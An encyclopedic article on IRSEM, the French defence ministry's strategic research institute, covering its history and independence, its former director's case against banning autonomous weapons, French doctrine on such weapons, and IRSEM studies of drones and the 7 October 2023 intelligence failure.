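# IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, and its work on military AI

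## What IRSEM is and how it works

The Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire (IRSEM) is the strategic research institute of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces (the Ministry of Defence until 2017). It is based at the École militaire, a complex of military schools and research bodies in Paris, and has a staff of about forty civilians and officers. Most of its researchers hold doctorates in the social sciences or humanities. The ministry funds the institute and appoints its director, and the researchers divide their time between studies for the ministry and public work. The public work covers autonomous weapons, military AI, nuclear deterrence and online information manipulation, along with a larger body of regional studies on Russia, China, Africa and the Middle East.

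Much of the public record about IRSEM comes from Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who directed the institute from 2016 to 2022 and published regular accounts of its progress. Most of the rest comes from ministry orders, job notices and the institute's website. Jeangène Vilmer is a scholar trained in philosophy, law and political science, and is known in the AI debate for arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons.

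### Origins and legal status

IRSEM's first research posts date from September 2009, and Hervé Morin, then defence minister, inaugurated the institute on 6 October. In his tenth-anniversary speech, *Dix ans de l'IRSEM (2009-2019)*, Jeangène Vilmer (2019) traces it to a merger of three ministry study centres, for defence social science, defence history and research in higher military education. It also absorbed the research side of a fourth body, the armaments college CHEAr, so some accounts count four centres. Morin wanted French strategic research to be more visible abroad, to appear more often in English and to stop losing its young scholars to foreign employers. He also wanted IRSEM to become the pillar of a doctoral school of European scope. In the speech, Jeangène Vilmer claimed progress on the other aims but conceded that the doctoral school still did not exist.

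IRSEM received its legal basis on 15 October 2010, a year after it opened. Under the Ministère de la Défense's *Arrêté portant organisation de l'institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire* (2010), it was a "service à compétence nationale", a ministry service with a nationwide remit, and answered to the armed forces staff through the staff's deputy chief for human resources. In January 2015 the ministry organised its new directorate for international relations and strategy, the DGRIS, and gave one of the directorate's units the job of following IRSEM's activity (Ministère de la Défense, 2015). A second order, the Ministère de la Défense's *Arrêté portant organisation de l'institut de recherche stratégique de l'Ecole militaire* (2016), signed on 22 December 2015, made the institute an "external body" of the DGRIS, under its director for defence strategy, foresight and counter-proliferation.

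IRSEM's governance rules changed along with its supervisor. The 2015 order dropped the 2010 requirement that the director be a university professor or a general. Both orders give six officials or their representatives seats by right on IRSEM's scientific council, including the chief of the defence staff, the head of the minister's office and the head of the procurement agency. The 2010 order added fourteen experts chosen for their scientific standing. The 2015 order cut the experts to eight, raising the officials' share of the two groups' combined seats from 30 to 43 per cent. It also gave the six officials, without the experts, the power to define the institute's fields of study.

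### What it does, and for whom

IRSEM lists four missions: research, support for a "next generation" of defence scholars, teaching in military schools, and public debate. Internal studies respond to requests from the DGRIS, the armed forces staff and other services, while external research goes to scholars and the wider public through IRSEM's own series, academic journals and books. Researchers lecture and supervise dissertations mainly at the École de guerre, the staff college, and at the Centre des hautes études militaires, a school for senior officers. In a job description for a research post, IRSEM (2025) asks for nearly all of this work, including publishing in peer-reviewed journals, organising conferences, teaching officers and supervising juniors.

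Parliament also consults IRSEM researchers. In March 2026, the defence committee questioned two of them, specialists in European security and the Near East, in a closed session, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026).

A mid-2026 recruitment notice, the Ministère des Armées' *Assistant de recherche F/H*, puts the staff at about forty, spread over six departments. Two of these are regional: one covers Europe, the transatlantic area and Russia, the other Africa, Asia and the Middle East. A third studies the armed forces and society. The work on AI and related technology falls mostly to the remaining departments, which IRSEM describes on its 2026 team page:

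- Strategies, Norms and Doctrines covers the law of armed conflict as it bears on cyber operations, AI and robotics, and also nuclear deterrence and arms control.
- Armament and Defence Economics takes in the strategic effects of new technology.
- Intelligence, Anticipation and Influence Strategies studies information manipulation and combines academic research with open-source investigation.

No IRSEM department works only on AI, and no researcher on the list has AI in their job title. The closest posts cover cyberspace and new forms of warfare.

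Competitive grants supplement the ministry's funding. An IRSEM team won its first grant from the national research agency, the ANR, in 2020. A later one funded the CIGAIA project, which IRSEM (2026) reports ended on 30 June 2026. Yves Auffret of IRSEM coordinated it with the air force academy's research centre and a computer science laboratory on the Côte d'Azur. The teams used an AI algorithm to extract arguments and counter-arguments from online controversies about the war in Ukraine.

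### The directors, and the reform of 2016

Frédéric Charillon, a professor, was the first director and left in 2015. IRSEM had no director for the first half of 2016, and its secretary general, Marie-Noëlle Quiot, ran it alone. Jeangène Vilmer took over on 15 June. He had worked on the foreign ministry's policy planning staff (CAPS) and taught in the War Studies department of King's College London, and he wanted France to have a comparable discipline. His opening programme, *L'IRSEM évolue* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016), set two aims: to "universitariser" the institute, meaning to make it credible to universities, and to "opérationnaliser" it, meaning to make it useful to the ministry. He thought the two aims were compatible, and warned that a badly placed institute would fail at both.

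Two years later, at the request of the DGRIS, Jeangène Vilmer (2018), in *La réforme de l'IRSEM*, put numbers on the result.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff (June 2016; autumn 2018) | 37 | 45 |
| Permanent researchers (same dates) | 20 | 26 |
| Research papers, without translations (2015–16; 2017–18) | 7 | 16 |
| Reports, without translations (2015–16; 2017–18) | 5 | 8 |
| Events organised (2015–16; 2017–18) | 10 | 91 |
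| Research trips abroad (2015–16; 2017–18) | 57 | 100 |
| Internal studies for the ministry (2016; 2018) | 6 | 12 |

The direction of change is credible, but the starting point accounts for much of the size of some increases. The institute had no director for half of the baseline year. The event count comes from IRSEM's newsletter, which appeared eight times that year and eleven times in 2017–18, so the early figure may be too low. The person who reported the improvement was also responsible for it.

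Recruitment changed most. Candidates from outside the ministry now needed a doctorate and a publication record, and had an hour-long interview with a panel of eight managers and heads of research. New researchers came from posts at King's College London, the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik in Berlin, and universities in Bogotá, Leuven and Montreal. A colonel and a military armaments engineer headed two of the five departments at the time. Jeangène Vilmer said that by 2019 nearly half of IRSEM's output was in English.

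There is less public evidence of IRSEM's usefulness to the ministry, since most of that work is internal. IRSEM signed a performance contract for 2017–2019 with the five ministry bodies that govern its work, and began sending about twenty short internal notes a year to senior officials. Jeangène Vilmer credited François Delerue, one of his researchers, with largely inspiring a legal strategy for cyber defence that the ministry was then drafting. About fifty young researchers helped prepare the government's 2017 strategic review, which acknowledges their contribution in one sentence without specifying what difference it made.

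Staff turnover was heavy. In *Que sont-ils devenus*, Jeangène Vilmer (2022) counts 48 researchers hired and 36 departed in six years. Of the 32 in post in June 2022, 17 were on fixed-term contracts, which can run for little more than five years. Of the 22 former fixed-term researchers he tracked, nine found posts in higher education or research, five took postdoctoral contracts, four joined ministries, two went to think tanks and two became independent scholars.

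Marjorie Vanbaelinghem, listed as acting director in IRSEM's *News*, followed him. The minister then chose Martial Foucault, a Sciences Po professor who had run the political research centre CEVIPOF for ten years. Foucault took office on 1 October 2024 and remains director in 2026. According to the Ministère des Armées' announcement, *Nomination de Martial Foucault, directeur de l'institut de recherche stratégique* (2024), his task is to develop "a new ambition" for the institute and raise its standing in France and abroad.

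### Publications and their review

Charillon's institute had about ten publication series, most of them dormant by 2015. Jeangène Vilmer kept four: a newsletter, research papers, reports and a journal. The list has grown again since, and the formats now run roughly from short to long:

- Strategic briefs are comments of about two pages on a current question.
- Research papers (*Notes de recherche*) were meant to run from five to fifteen pages, though some are longer.
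- Reports (*Études*) run to forty pages or more. Number 136, from June 2026, has 116.
- Focus is a newer series. IRSEM's *Publications* page gives its third number, from October 2025, as an investigation of a Chinese influence network by Paul Charon and the company Tadaweb.
- *Veille stratégique* is a monitoring bulletin. Its fourth number, in June 2026, followed China's military presence abroad.

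*Les Champs de Mars*, IRSEM's academic journal, dates from 1996 and is older than the institute. It lost its publisher in 2013 and stopped appearing in 2015. Presses de Sciences Po, a university press, revived it in August 2017 with a plan for two issues a year and editorial committees of sixty French and foreign academics. The journal has fallen behind that schedule. At two issues a year, number 39, on nuclear weapons, would have come out in 2022, but IRSEM (2025) announced it only in January 2025.

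Reviewers for the journal read submissions without knowing who wrote them. The rules for the other series are less clear, and a two-page brief or a report may not have been blind reviewed. The scientific director validates publications, and according to IRSEM's website the scientific council also conducts "double-blind peer review" of members' research. Under the 2015 order, however, the council only gives an opinion on texts that the management chooses to send it.

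### Support for young researchers

IRSEM funds postdoctoral researchers and helps doctoral students travel to conferences and field sites. By 2016 it had supported more than a hundred young scholars. Its postdocs used to receive an allowance with no social protection, but from 2017 they had one-year employment contracts, renewable once, through a university or the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Under the current "Résident" programme, IRSEM offers three two-year contracts each year to candidates from any discipline in the humanities and social sciences who work on defence, strategy or security (IRSEM, 2025).

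IRSEM took over the monthly young researchers' seminar from the centres that merged in 2009, according to Jeangène Vilmer's *La relève stratégique* (2020). Doctoral students present work in progress and an outside discussant responds. In January 2025, for instance, David Billeau presented research on minefields along the Turkish–Syrian border, including the trouble he had doing fieldwork in Turkey. The discussant was a director of operations from the charity Handicap International. Students of the ministry's historical service also attend.

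This support has helped create a field that French universities had largely neglected, but has also tied it to one funder. Jean-Vincent Holeindre, IRSEM's scientific director in 2019, had held a ministry doctoral grant. According to IRSEM's *Pr. Martial Foucault*, the present director wrote his thesis with money from the ministry's procurement agency. All four research apprentices who went on from IRSEM to a doctorate between 2016 and 2022 had ministry funding.

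### How independent is it?

IRSEM's publications carry a notice that they express only their authors' views, not an official position of the ministry. Jeangène Vilmer explained this principle most fully in his anniversary speech. He said that the institute is not financially independent, because it belongs to the ministry, but that it is editorially independent, in that no other part of the ministry reads its publications before they appear. For that reason, he said, what it publishes does not bind the minister.

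IRSEM's freedom to publish without outside clearance has a weak formal basis. Neither the 2010 order nor the 2015 order mentions editorial independence or academic freedom. Both make the director, whom the minister appoints, responsible for what the institute publishes. The freedom therefore depends on successive directors and ministers maintaining the practice. It also covers only finished texts. The ministry has formal powers over the fields of study, the management and the budget, and researchers are expected to give about half their time to the ministry's requests and IRSEM's own series. Because the ministry can influence research before a paper is written, it has little need to censor the result.

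French academics have long had such doubts. Some hold that working closely with the politicians and officers who decide on and wage wars threatens a researcher's independence, and they treat researchers who do so as advisers to the prince. Jeangène Vilmer called the doubts legitimate where they did not conceal plain antimilitarism, but replied that countries with established War Studies departments do not share them. The comparison is limited because his favourite example, King's College London, is a university, while IRSEM is part of a ministry. His career figures, which show that universities will hire IRSEM's former researchers, are better evidence, but more of the quality of their work than of their freedom while they were there.

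He acknowledged that the institute could end up too outward-looking to be useful to the ministry and too close to it to be credible among scholars. But he also considered it an advantage that IRSEM researchers help produce doctrine and learn things they could not learn outside. An IRSEM author may know a subject from the inside, but may also have advised on the policy they are writing about, in a note the public will never see. The disclaimer establishes who is responsible for a text but does not disclose such ties. A 2021 report on Chinese influence operations later tested this arrangement publicly.

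## The case against banning autonomous weapons, and French doctrine

In *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer (2014) opposed a preventive ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, in French SALA) and proposed safeguards instead. He was teaching at Sciences Po at the time and became director of IRSEM a year and a half later. A footnote identifies the views as his own. A slightly altered English translation, *Terminator Ethics* (2015), appeared in *Ethics & International Affairs* in March of that year, with a note distinguishing his opinions from those of the French foreign ministry. The essay is therefore not an IRSEM publication, but it is connected to the institute through its author.

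He wrote it at the start of the international debate. A group of NGOs had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to press for a ban. In May 2014 France organised and chaired the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

### What counts as autonomous

Much of the essay concerns definitions, because Jeangène Vilmer thought both sides were exploiting loose ones. An automated system follows fixed rules to carry out a set task in a controlled environment. He compared the Phalanx, a defensive system that the US Navy has used since 1980, to a vending machine, because the same signal always produces the same action. An autonomous system determines whether and when to act in a changing environment, which makes it harder to predict. He saw a continuum between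 the two. A single weapon can combine them, for instance by navigating autonomously while its firing stays automated, but only targeting and firing matter for the debate.

Specialists usually sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop" of decision. The essay gives this picture of what was acceptable in 2014:

| Place of the human | What the human does | Example | Accepted use |
|---|---|---|---|
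| In the loop | Decides to fire | Homing missiles, armed drones | Lethal, in attack and defence |
| On the loop | Supervises and can interrupt | Antimissile defences | Lethal, in defence only, against equipment |
| Out of the loop | Does not supervise | Electronic jammers | Non-lethal, against equipment |

He considered the scheme too simple because a weapon can switch from remote control to supervision and then to no supervision. He defined LAWS as weapon systems that, once activated, can acquire and engage targets without human intervention or supervision, while adapting to a changing environment.

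The words "once activated" explain why he called the "fully" autonomous weapon a false problem. People design, program and deploy every weapon, so full autonomy would require machines that other machines had designed and programmed. He also doubted that any army wanted a weapon beyond its control. Still, including or omitting the qualifier could help an argument. The NGO PAX cited a poll in which most Americans opposed totally autonomous lethal robots, but left out the word "totally". Some governments, and he gave Japan as an example, defined LAWS as "fully" autonomous so that they could renounce weapons nobody was going to build and make the problem disappear. The real dispute, he wrote, was about partially autonomous weapons and how much control people should keep over them.

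### Replies to the objections

The philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, most NGOs and the Vatican hold that letting a machine choose and attack a human target violates human dignity, whatever the results. Jeangène Vilmer replied that they assume what they need to prove, since they neither define dignity nor explain how the machine violates it. He doubted that it matters morally whether a person or a machine kills a lawful target, and suggested that the real killer may be whoever wrote the program. He put the question to Sparrow at a conference in Toronto in 2014. By his account, Sparrow had to conclude that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki respected its victims' dignity more than any strike by a lethal autonomous weapon would, only because the bombers had pilots.

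That example refutes the view that death by machine is always worse, but someone could still hold that it adds a wrong to be weighed alongside the number of dead.

The American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell made a case for a ban that is harder for Jeangène Vilmer to answer. In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), she argued that law and ethics both require a human to make the decision to kill close to the time of the killing. A programmer who wrote the rules months earlier does not meet that condition, so he cannot answer her by pointing to the programmer. The main question is whether a general decision made in advance can replace a judgment about the particular people in front of the weapon. Jeangène Vilmer's best response is the practical one of using such weapons only where nobody needs to make that judgment.

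He conceded that establishing responsibility would be more complicated, but not impossible. The state, the inventor, the programmer, the contractor or the commander might be held responsible, but it is also possible that none of them would be. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, and a commander who had no reason to expect an error may have had neither.

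Critics also feared that governments would go to war more readily if machines took the risks. He answered that armies were adding robots to human units, not replacing soldiers with them as the critics imagined. This is his weakest reply, because the objection depends only on a fall in expected casualties, and he listed lower risk to soldiers among the advantages of LAWS. By 2021 he himself named a lower threshold for the use of force among the risks of partially autonomous weapons.

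He treated international humanitarian law as the most important objection, and conceded much of it. He wrote that roboticists reduce the law to commands such as "if it's a civilian, do not fire". But a soldier may lawfully fire on a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and may not fire on a combatant who is out of action through wounds or surrender. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires comparing the likely harm to civilians with the expected military advantage in each case, which he said a machine could not do.

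But humans break these rules too, and he refused to demand perfection from machines alone. He adopted the "Arkin test", which the ethicist George Lucas named after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A machine passes if its makers can demonstrate that it respects the law of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. He suggested first showing the machine videos of people's behaviour and comparing its classifications with those of humans. If it passed, there might even be a duty to deploy it, because commanders should spare their soldiers unnecessary risk. He was more cautious about the claim that machines would behave better because they have no emotions. They would not act from fear or revenge, but they would also lack the compassion that leads some soldiers to refuse an unlawful order.

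The test sets a sensible standard but does not show that anyone can measure whether a machine meets it. A video exercise would check recognition but not proportionality, the part of the law that he considered beyond machines. An average score could also hide a fault that every copy of the software shares.

His case against a preventive ban rests partly on this uncertainty. Campaigners often cited the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, but people already knew from experience that mines could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, while nobody had yet seen LAWS in operation. He admitted that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was a real precedent for acting early, though an unusual one. He thought the precautionary principle could also count against a ban, which might block weapons that would have spared civilians. A ban might hamper civilian technology too, and states might ignore it.

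### The safeguards, with an example

In place of a ban, the Ethics & International Affairs version sets out six safeguards:

- States must review the legality of a new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A weapon that cannot respect the law should never enter service.
- The weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank. It leaves alone civilian objects that may have become targets through their location or use.
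- Commanders use it under water, at sea, in the air or in space, where the risk to civilians is low, and keep it out of cities.
- Programmers rank its targets. Lockheed Martin's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System could identify both surface-to-air missiles and T-72 tanks but would destroy only the missiles.
- In an unforeseen situation the weapon holds its fire and consults its commander. He noted that an enemy could stage such situations to paralyse it.
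- A human can still switch off the firing function, even when nobody is supervising the weapon.

Suppose an army sends such a weapon against an anti-aircraft battery in an empty desert. Lawyers have approved it for missions of this kind. The battery is military by nature, stands far from any civilian and comes first in the ranking. Nothing unforeseen triggers the doubt rule, and the commander has no reason to use the veto. The strike goes ahead without the machine having to tell a civilian from a soldier.

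Jeangène Vilmer himself raised the case of the same battery in a school playground. The legal review cannot help, because it took place long before the mission. The battery is still military by nature and still ranks first, so those two rules would let the strike proceed. The doubt rule helps only if the software recognises the playground as a reason to stop, and he considered that kind of judgement about context difficult for machines. The veto works only if someone is watching and has a working link. Preventing the strike therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of setting, and he argued that controlling where commanders deploy the weapon is enough.

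That answer works as long as the setting stays the same. A mobile battery can leave the desert and park beside a school after the weapon has launched, or refugees can walk past it. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the less the commander's original decision accounts for what the weapon may encounter. The essay proposes no limit on search time or area.

### Human control in practice

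A human veto is also a weak safeguard if people approve whatever the machine proposes. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher on military AI, argued in 2026 that soldiers are being reduced to this role. The deputy Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, also warned that as algorithms speed up operations and become harder to interpret, humans may end up only formally approving decisions that software has largely prepared.

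Jeangène Vilmer anticipated part of this in his essay, which gives the standard example of meaningless control, an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. But he thought "meaningful human control" was too vague to support a ban, and his six safeguards do not specify how much time or information an operator needs, so a weapon could satisfy all of them while its operator approved targets every few seconds.

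Ukraine is a harder setting than the ones he had in mind. Jamming there often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and both armies have used drones with software that keeps tracking a target after the pilot has selected it. These drones still fit the essay's classification, since they resemble homing missiles with a human in the loop. But two of his safeguards fail when the link is cut, because the pilot cannot veto a strike and the drone cannot consult anyone. Much of the fighting also takes place in and around towns, where he expected autonomous weapons to be of little use. The pressure on human control has come from weapons that are less than fully autonomous, and in June 2026 Pribetich still considered it debatable whether any strictly fully autonomous system was in operation.

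### French doctrine since 2019

The ministry published its AI strategy, *Rapport de la Task Force IA*, in September 2019. The strategy described France's position in the UN talks as "realist", holding that LAWS did not exist and that a preventive ban would not resolve the legal and ethical problems. It said France had no plans for fully autonomous systems that would completely escape human control in defining and carrying out their mission. The ministry also expected well-controlled AI to help soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians, and promised a permanent ethics committee.

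On 10 January 2020, Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, asked the new Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion on autonomous weapons. The committee is advisory, and the minister nominates its eighteen members. Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) divides these weapons into two categories.

The committee defined LAWS as weapons programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and to compute decisions without any assessment of the situation by human command. It rejected their use, manufacture and export, arguing that they would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces, and offer no assurance of respect for humanitarian law. It also invoked the dignity of French soldiers, whereas the objection Jeangène Vilmer had answered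 in 2014 concerned the dignity of the people such weapons kill.

A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (in French SALIA) works within a framework that it cannot change. After assessing the situation, commanders may assign it the tasks of identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space that the desert example lacked. The committee saw military advantages in such weapons, including faster reactions to hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, but also risks, such as blind trust in the machine and a temptation to use force too often because fewer soldiers are in danger. The committee's conditions include legal review throughout the weapon's life, training for everyone in the chain of command and, where necessary, emergency deactivation. Only the chain of command may change a mission's targets, and machine learning should normally take place offline.

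The committee did not require a human to approve each shot. It left open whether a partially autonomous weapon may itself select targets and open fire, and referred the question to a risk analysis for each function. Pribetich, by contrast, describes the French approach as one in which a human makes the final decision to engage. A weapon that searches for targets inside a fixed zone for a fixed time, and fires without human approval, would be a LAWS under the essay's definition but could count as partially autonomous, and so be permissible, under the committee's.

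France had thus adopted the kind of definition that the essay had described as a way for states to avoid the problem, and Jeangène Vilmer, who wrote the essay, had helped to draft it. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an article for the American website War on the Rocks, he confirmed that he was a member of the committee and asked whether France was rejecting something nobody wanted in order to legitimise the weapons it did want. He called the concern legitimate but denied any such intention. He wrote that people tend to assume a weapon is either autonomous or not, and that the new category directs attention to the weapons that matter, which are legitimate only under certain conditions. He put existing loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, in this category.

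This is a good defence of a middle category, but it does not explain why the forbidden category should begin only where a weapon can rewrite its own rules. The committee itself recorded that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to do so. Pribetich finds the French criterion too formal and argues that states could get around it by building weapons just below the line and quickly raising their autonomy in wartime.

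The ministry immediately adopted the narrow definition. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, the ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons able to change their rules for lethal force beyond the framework initially set, and promised to study the rest of the opinion. At the ministry's request, the Defence Ethics Committee later returned to the wider subject in its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025).

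French practice has since moved towards more partial autonomy. The ministry launched AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, in 2024. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, a summary of a senators' report on drone warfare, also lists the ASGARD supercomputer, in service since September 2025, and PENDRAGON, a robotic combat unit planned for 2027. According to the same summary, France already uses partially autonomous weapons under human control. In a report from its 2025–2026 session, the Sénat judged that the armed forces had begun to transform but were still far from the necessary change of scale. These facts do not show how long operators have to examine a target, or how often they refuse a machine's proposal.

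In the UN talks, France has long preferred a political commitment over a preventive ban. At a committee session recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), two deputies endorsed the Franco-German aim of a strong political commitment with regular reviews of technology. They wanted to stay within the CCW because the United States, Russia and China take part in it. Pribetich's 2026 report instead supports a binding treaty, and the Assemblée's foreign affairs committee examined his resolution that July. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it would be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so France did not block the decision, but it is not clear from this whether France wants a binding text.

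### How much of this came from IRSEM?

The best evidence of influence is in a parliamentary report, *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020). De Ganay and Gouttefarde questioned Jeangène Vilmer as director of IRSEM and wrote that they had adopted his definition of autonomous weapons as those able to choose and engage a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. They also quoted his remark that autonomy is a continuum and not a staircase with three steps, which comes almost word for word from the 2014 essay. This shows that he carried his own earlier argument into an official text while speaking for the institute.

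The influence of IRSEM's director was still limited. He had presented the definition as one in common international use, and the deputies held about thirty hearings. They also narrowed it to weapons that people can stop only by destroying them, whereas in his essay a weapon with a human veto could still be a LAWS. The Defence Ethics Committee then quoted the deputies' definition in its 2021 opinion but adopted a different one, so the director's influence can be traced to the deputies' definition but not to the one in French doctrine.

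His seat on the committee is weaker evidence, although it brought him closer to the decision. The membership list gives his IRSEM title but does not record who proposed what, and he described the opinion as joint work. The other seventeen members included Guillaume Schlumberger, who headed the part of the DGRIS that supervises IRSEM, and Catherine Tessier, an engineer at the aerospace research centre ONERA who had published on robot autonomy. The committee took its concept of autonomy from robotics, so Tessier's expertise is at least as plausible a source as his. The committee praised the contributions of "Defence think tanks" in general terms.

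The similarity between the 2019 strategy and the essay is the weakest evidence that Jeangène Vilmer influenced French policy. Both reject a preventive ban and suggest that machines might help armies respect the law. But by his own account, France had renounced fully autonomous weapons in 2013, before he published the essay, and he had worked on the foreign ministry's policy planning staff before he joined IRSEM. His arguments may therefore reflect existing French policy as much as they influenced it.

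## Studies of military AI, drones and nuclear deterrence

IRSEM has published very little on military AI. Of the 42 most recent titles in its English catalogue, nearly all from 2022 to 2026, only Bozalka's *Information Warfare in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page brief, mentions AI. Four include the word "nuclear". IRSEM's newsletters for October 2025 and for March, May and June 2026 announce eleven publications, on subjects from Saudi diplomacy to disaster relief, and none has AI in its title. None of the reports numbered 116 to 127 does either, though number 127, Renault's *Surveiller sans voir* (2025), covers electronic surveillance at length.

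These lists include no IRSEM study of target-recognition software or of language models in military staffs, though studies of other subjects may discuss AI in passing without naming it in their titles. The most specific remarks on AI weapons in the newsletters come from an outside speaker, Ariane Thévenet of the University of Lille. At an IRSEM seminar in March 2026, she described how an aircraft plant in Shenyang was working with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on equipment for stealth fighters, and mentioned "Red Eyes", a virtual pilot for combat drones. IRSEM's summary covers the subject in two sentences and gives no indication of how well either system works. The army's own study centre, the Centre d'études stratégiques Terre, addressed AI more directly in *Démythifier l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025).

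IRSEM's closest work concerns the machines that AI increasingly runs or feeds, namely drones and surveillance sensors.

### Drones

Océane Zubeldia, a historian of technology in the armament and defence economics department, was an air force officer from 2003 to 2014, according to IRSEM. Her *Histoire des drones* (2012) reworks her doctoral thesis and covers the period since 1914. Perrin published it while she was still in the air force, so it is not an IRSEM work.

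Zubeldia wrote the research paper *Un espace européen des drones* for IRSEM with Chantal Lavallée of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (Lavallée and Zubeldia, 2018). They examined what the European Union and its members had done about military and civil drones, using EU documents, French parliamentary reports, company statements, press articles and academic studies.

On the military side, Lavallée and Zubeldia tried to explain why Europe still had no drone of its own in the MALE class (medium altitude, long endurance), which armed forces use for surveillance and targeting. EADS, the aerospace group that later became Airbus, launched the Euromale project in 2004, but it collapsed after France and Germany disagreed about the drone's endurance, altitude and payload. EADS tried again three years later with Advanced UAV and in 2010 with Talarion, and Dassault, Thales and Indra proposed a version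 of the Israeli Heron TP, but none of these projects succeeded. Lavallée and Zubeldia put the failures down mainly to weak political will, since governments saw intelligence and foreign operations as vital national interests and could already buy American or Israeli drones that met their armies' needs. In 2016 Germany, France, Italy and Spain began to define another common drone.

Lavallée and Zubeldia were more hopeful about civil drones. The EU was preparing common safety rules, which would let a manufacturer sell the same design across Europe, and was funding research on how drones could share airspace with other aircraft. Military drones need much of the same technology, especially the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft, so they expected the civil work to help military drone development.

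Their own history gives some reason for doubt, since Euromale did not fail for lack of airspace rules. They were right that cheap civil technology would matter to armies. In Ukraine, however, it came largely as Chinese-made quadcopters and components, and European regulation contributed little.

The paper is less useful on AI, because it treats drones as remotely piloted aircraft and discusses automation mainly as a way to fit them into air traffic. It also predates the mass use of small drones in Ukraine. Tourret (2025) examined mass drone use as a possible military revolution in *Désigne, détruit, domine*, but he wrote it for Ifri, an independent institute for international relations in Paris.

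### Sensors and the attack of 7 October 2023

Two IRSEM authors have studied the failure of Israel's border with Gaza, one of the world's most heavily monitored. On 7 October 2023 Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 250 hostages. A month later, *Une barrière trop intelligente ?* (Passot, 2023) described in two pages how the attackers had crossed the barrier. Olivier Passot is a retired brigadier general and an associate researcher at IRSEM who spent more than ten years in the Middle East.

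Israel had chosen a fairly light metal fence over a wall along most of the border. The fence was fitted with cameras, heat sensors and motion detectors, and soldiers in protected posts could fire remote-controlled guns mounted on small concrete towers. The system needed few troops, which suited an army that gave priority to Lebanon and the West Bank. Passot thought the choice made complete sense as a defence against small commando raids.

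Hamas attacked the arrangement in stages. Its fighters crawled to the fence at night without using radios. They stayed below the level of background noise from animals, wind and plants, which the operators had learned to ignore. Drones carrying explosives then destroyed generators, cameras, radars, relay antennas and some of the remote-controlled guns. Rockets and mortars sent the soldiers further back into their shelters, as procedure required, and covered the noise of the explosions at the fence. Within an hour the attackers had reached six posts several kilometres inside Israel, including a brigade headquarters. Passot notes that they used no cyberattacks or electronic jamming.

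Passot's account explains how sensors can fail together when they depend on the same generators and antennas. It also shows the risk of using technology to reduce the number of soldiers, because too few remained to fight once the sensors failed. But Passot wrote his two-page account within weeks of the attack, so he could not test his reconstruction against the later Israeli inquiries.

Renault's 64-page study examines why the Israeli intelligence services did not see the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 coming. He used the internal reports that military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published in early 2025, along with public statements, press interviews and earlier research on intelligence failures such as Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War.

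Renault found that Israel had come to depend too much on technical means of collecting intelligence. After Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, recruiting and meeting informants there became much more dangerous, and its intelligence services relied more on intercepted communications. In 2023 the army stopped systematically exploiting Hamas's radio traffic, which it considered to be of little use, and concentrated on mobile phones. Hamas apparently staged false conversations on those phones while it planned the real operation over wired lines in its tunnels.

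Yet he rejects the idea that Israel simply lacked information. The services had watched Hamas rehearse cross-border raids and kidnappings throughout 2023. They had a copy of a Hamas attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", that described breaches in the fence, paragliders and assaults on bases. In July an officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that the exercises closely matched the plan, and she repeated the warning on 4 and 5 October. A human source had also reported on Hamas's intentions. On the evening before the attack, the Shin Bet detected the sudden activation of many SIM cards in Gaza.

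Renault therefore attributes the failure as much to interpretation as to collection. Nobody questioned the services' assumptions, their bureaucratic routines got in the way, and relations with political leaders had broken down. He also warns against hindsight, because anyone who knows the outcome will find that the signs fit together.

This is probably the most useful IRSEM publication for thinking about AI in intelligence, although Renault writes about the intelligence services and not their software. A program that compared Hamas's exercises with captured plans would have repeated the comparison that the officer in Unit 8200 had already made. It might have done so earlier or more often, but her superiors would still have had to believe the result.

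The report of staged phone calls is based on press articles from the first days after the attack, and Renault words it cautiously. The internal inquiries are more authoritative, but the services were judging themselves, and Israel had held no official commission of inquiry when he wrote.

### AI as a research tool

IRSEM has also used AI in its own research, in the CIGAIA project on online controversies about the war in Ukraine. According to IRSEM, work began in January 2023 with funding from a 2022 call on "cognitive warfare" under ASTRID, a national research agency programme for research of interest to defence. Political scientists, historians and computer scientists worked together on the project.

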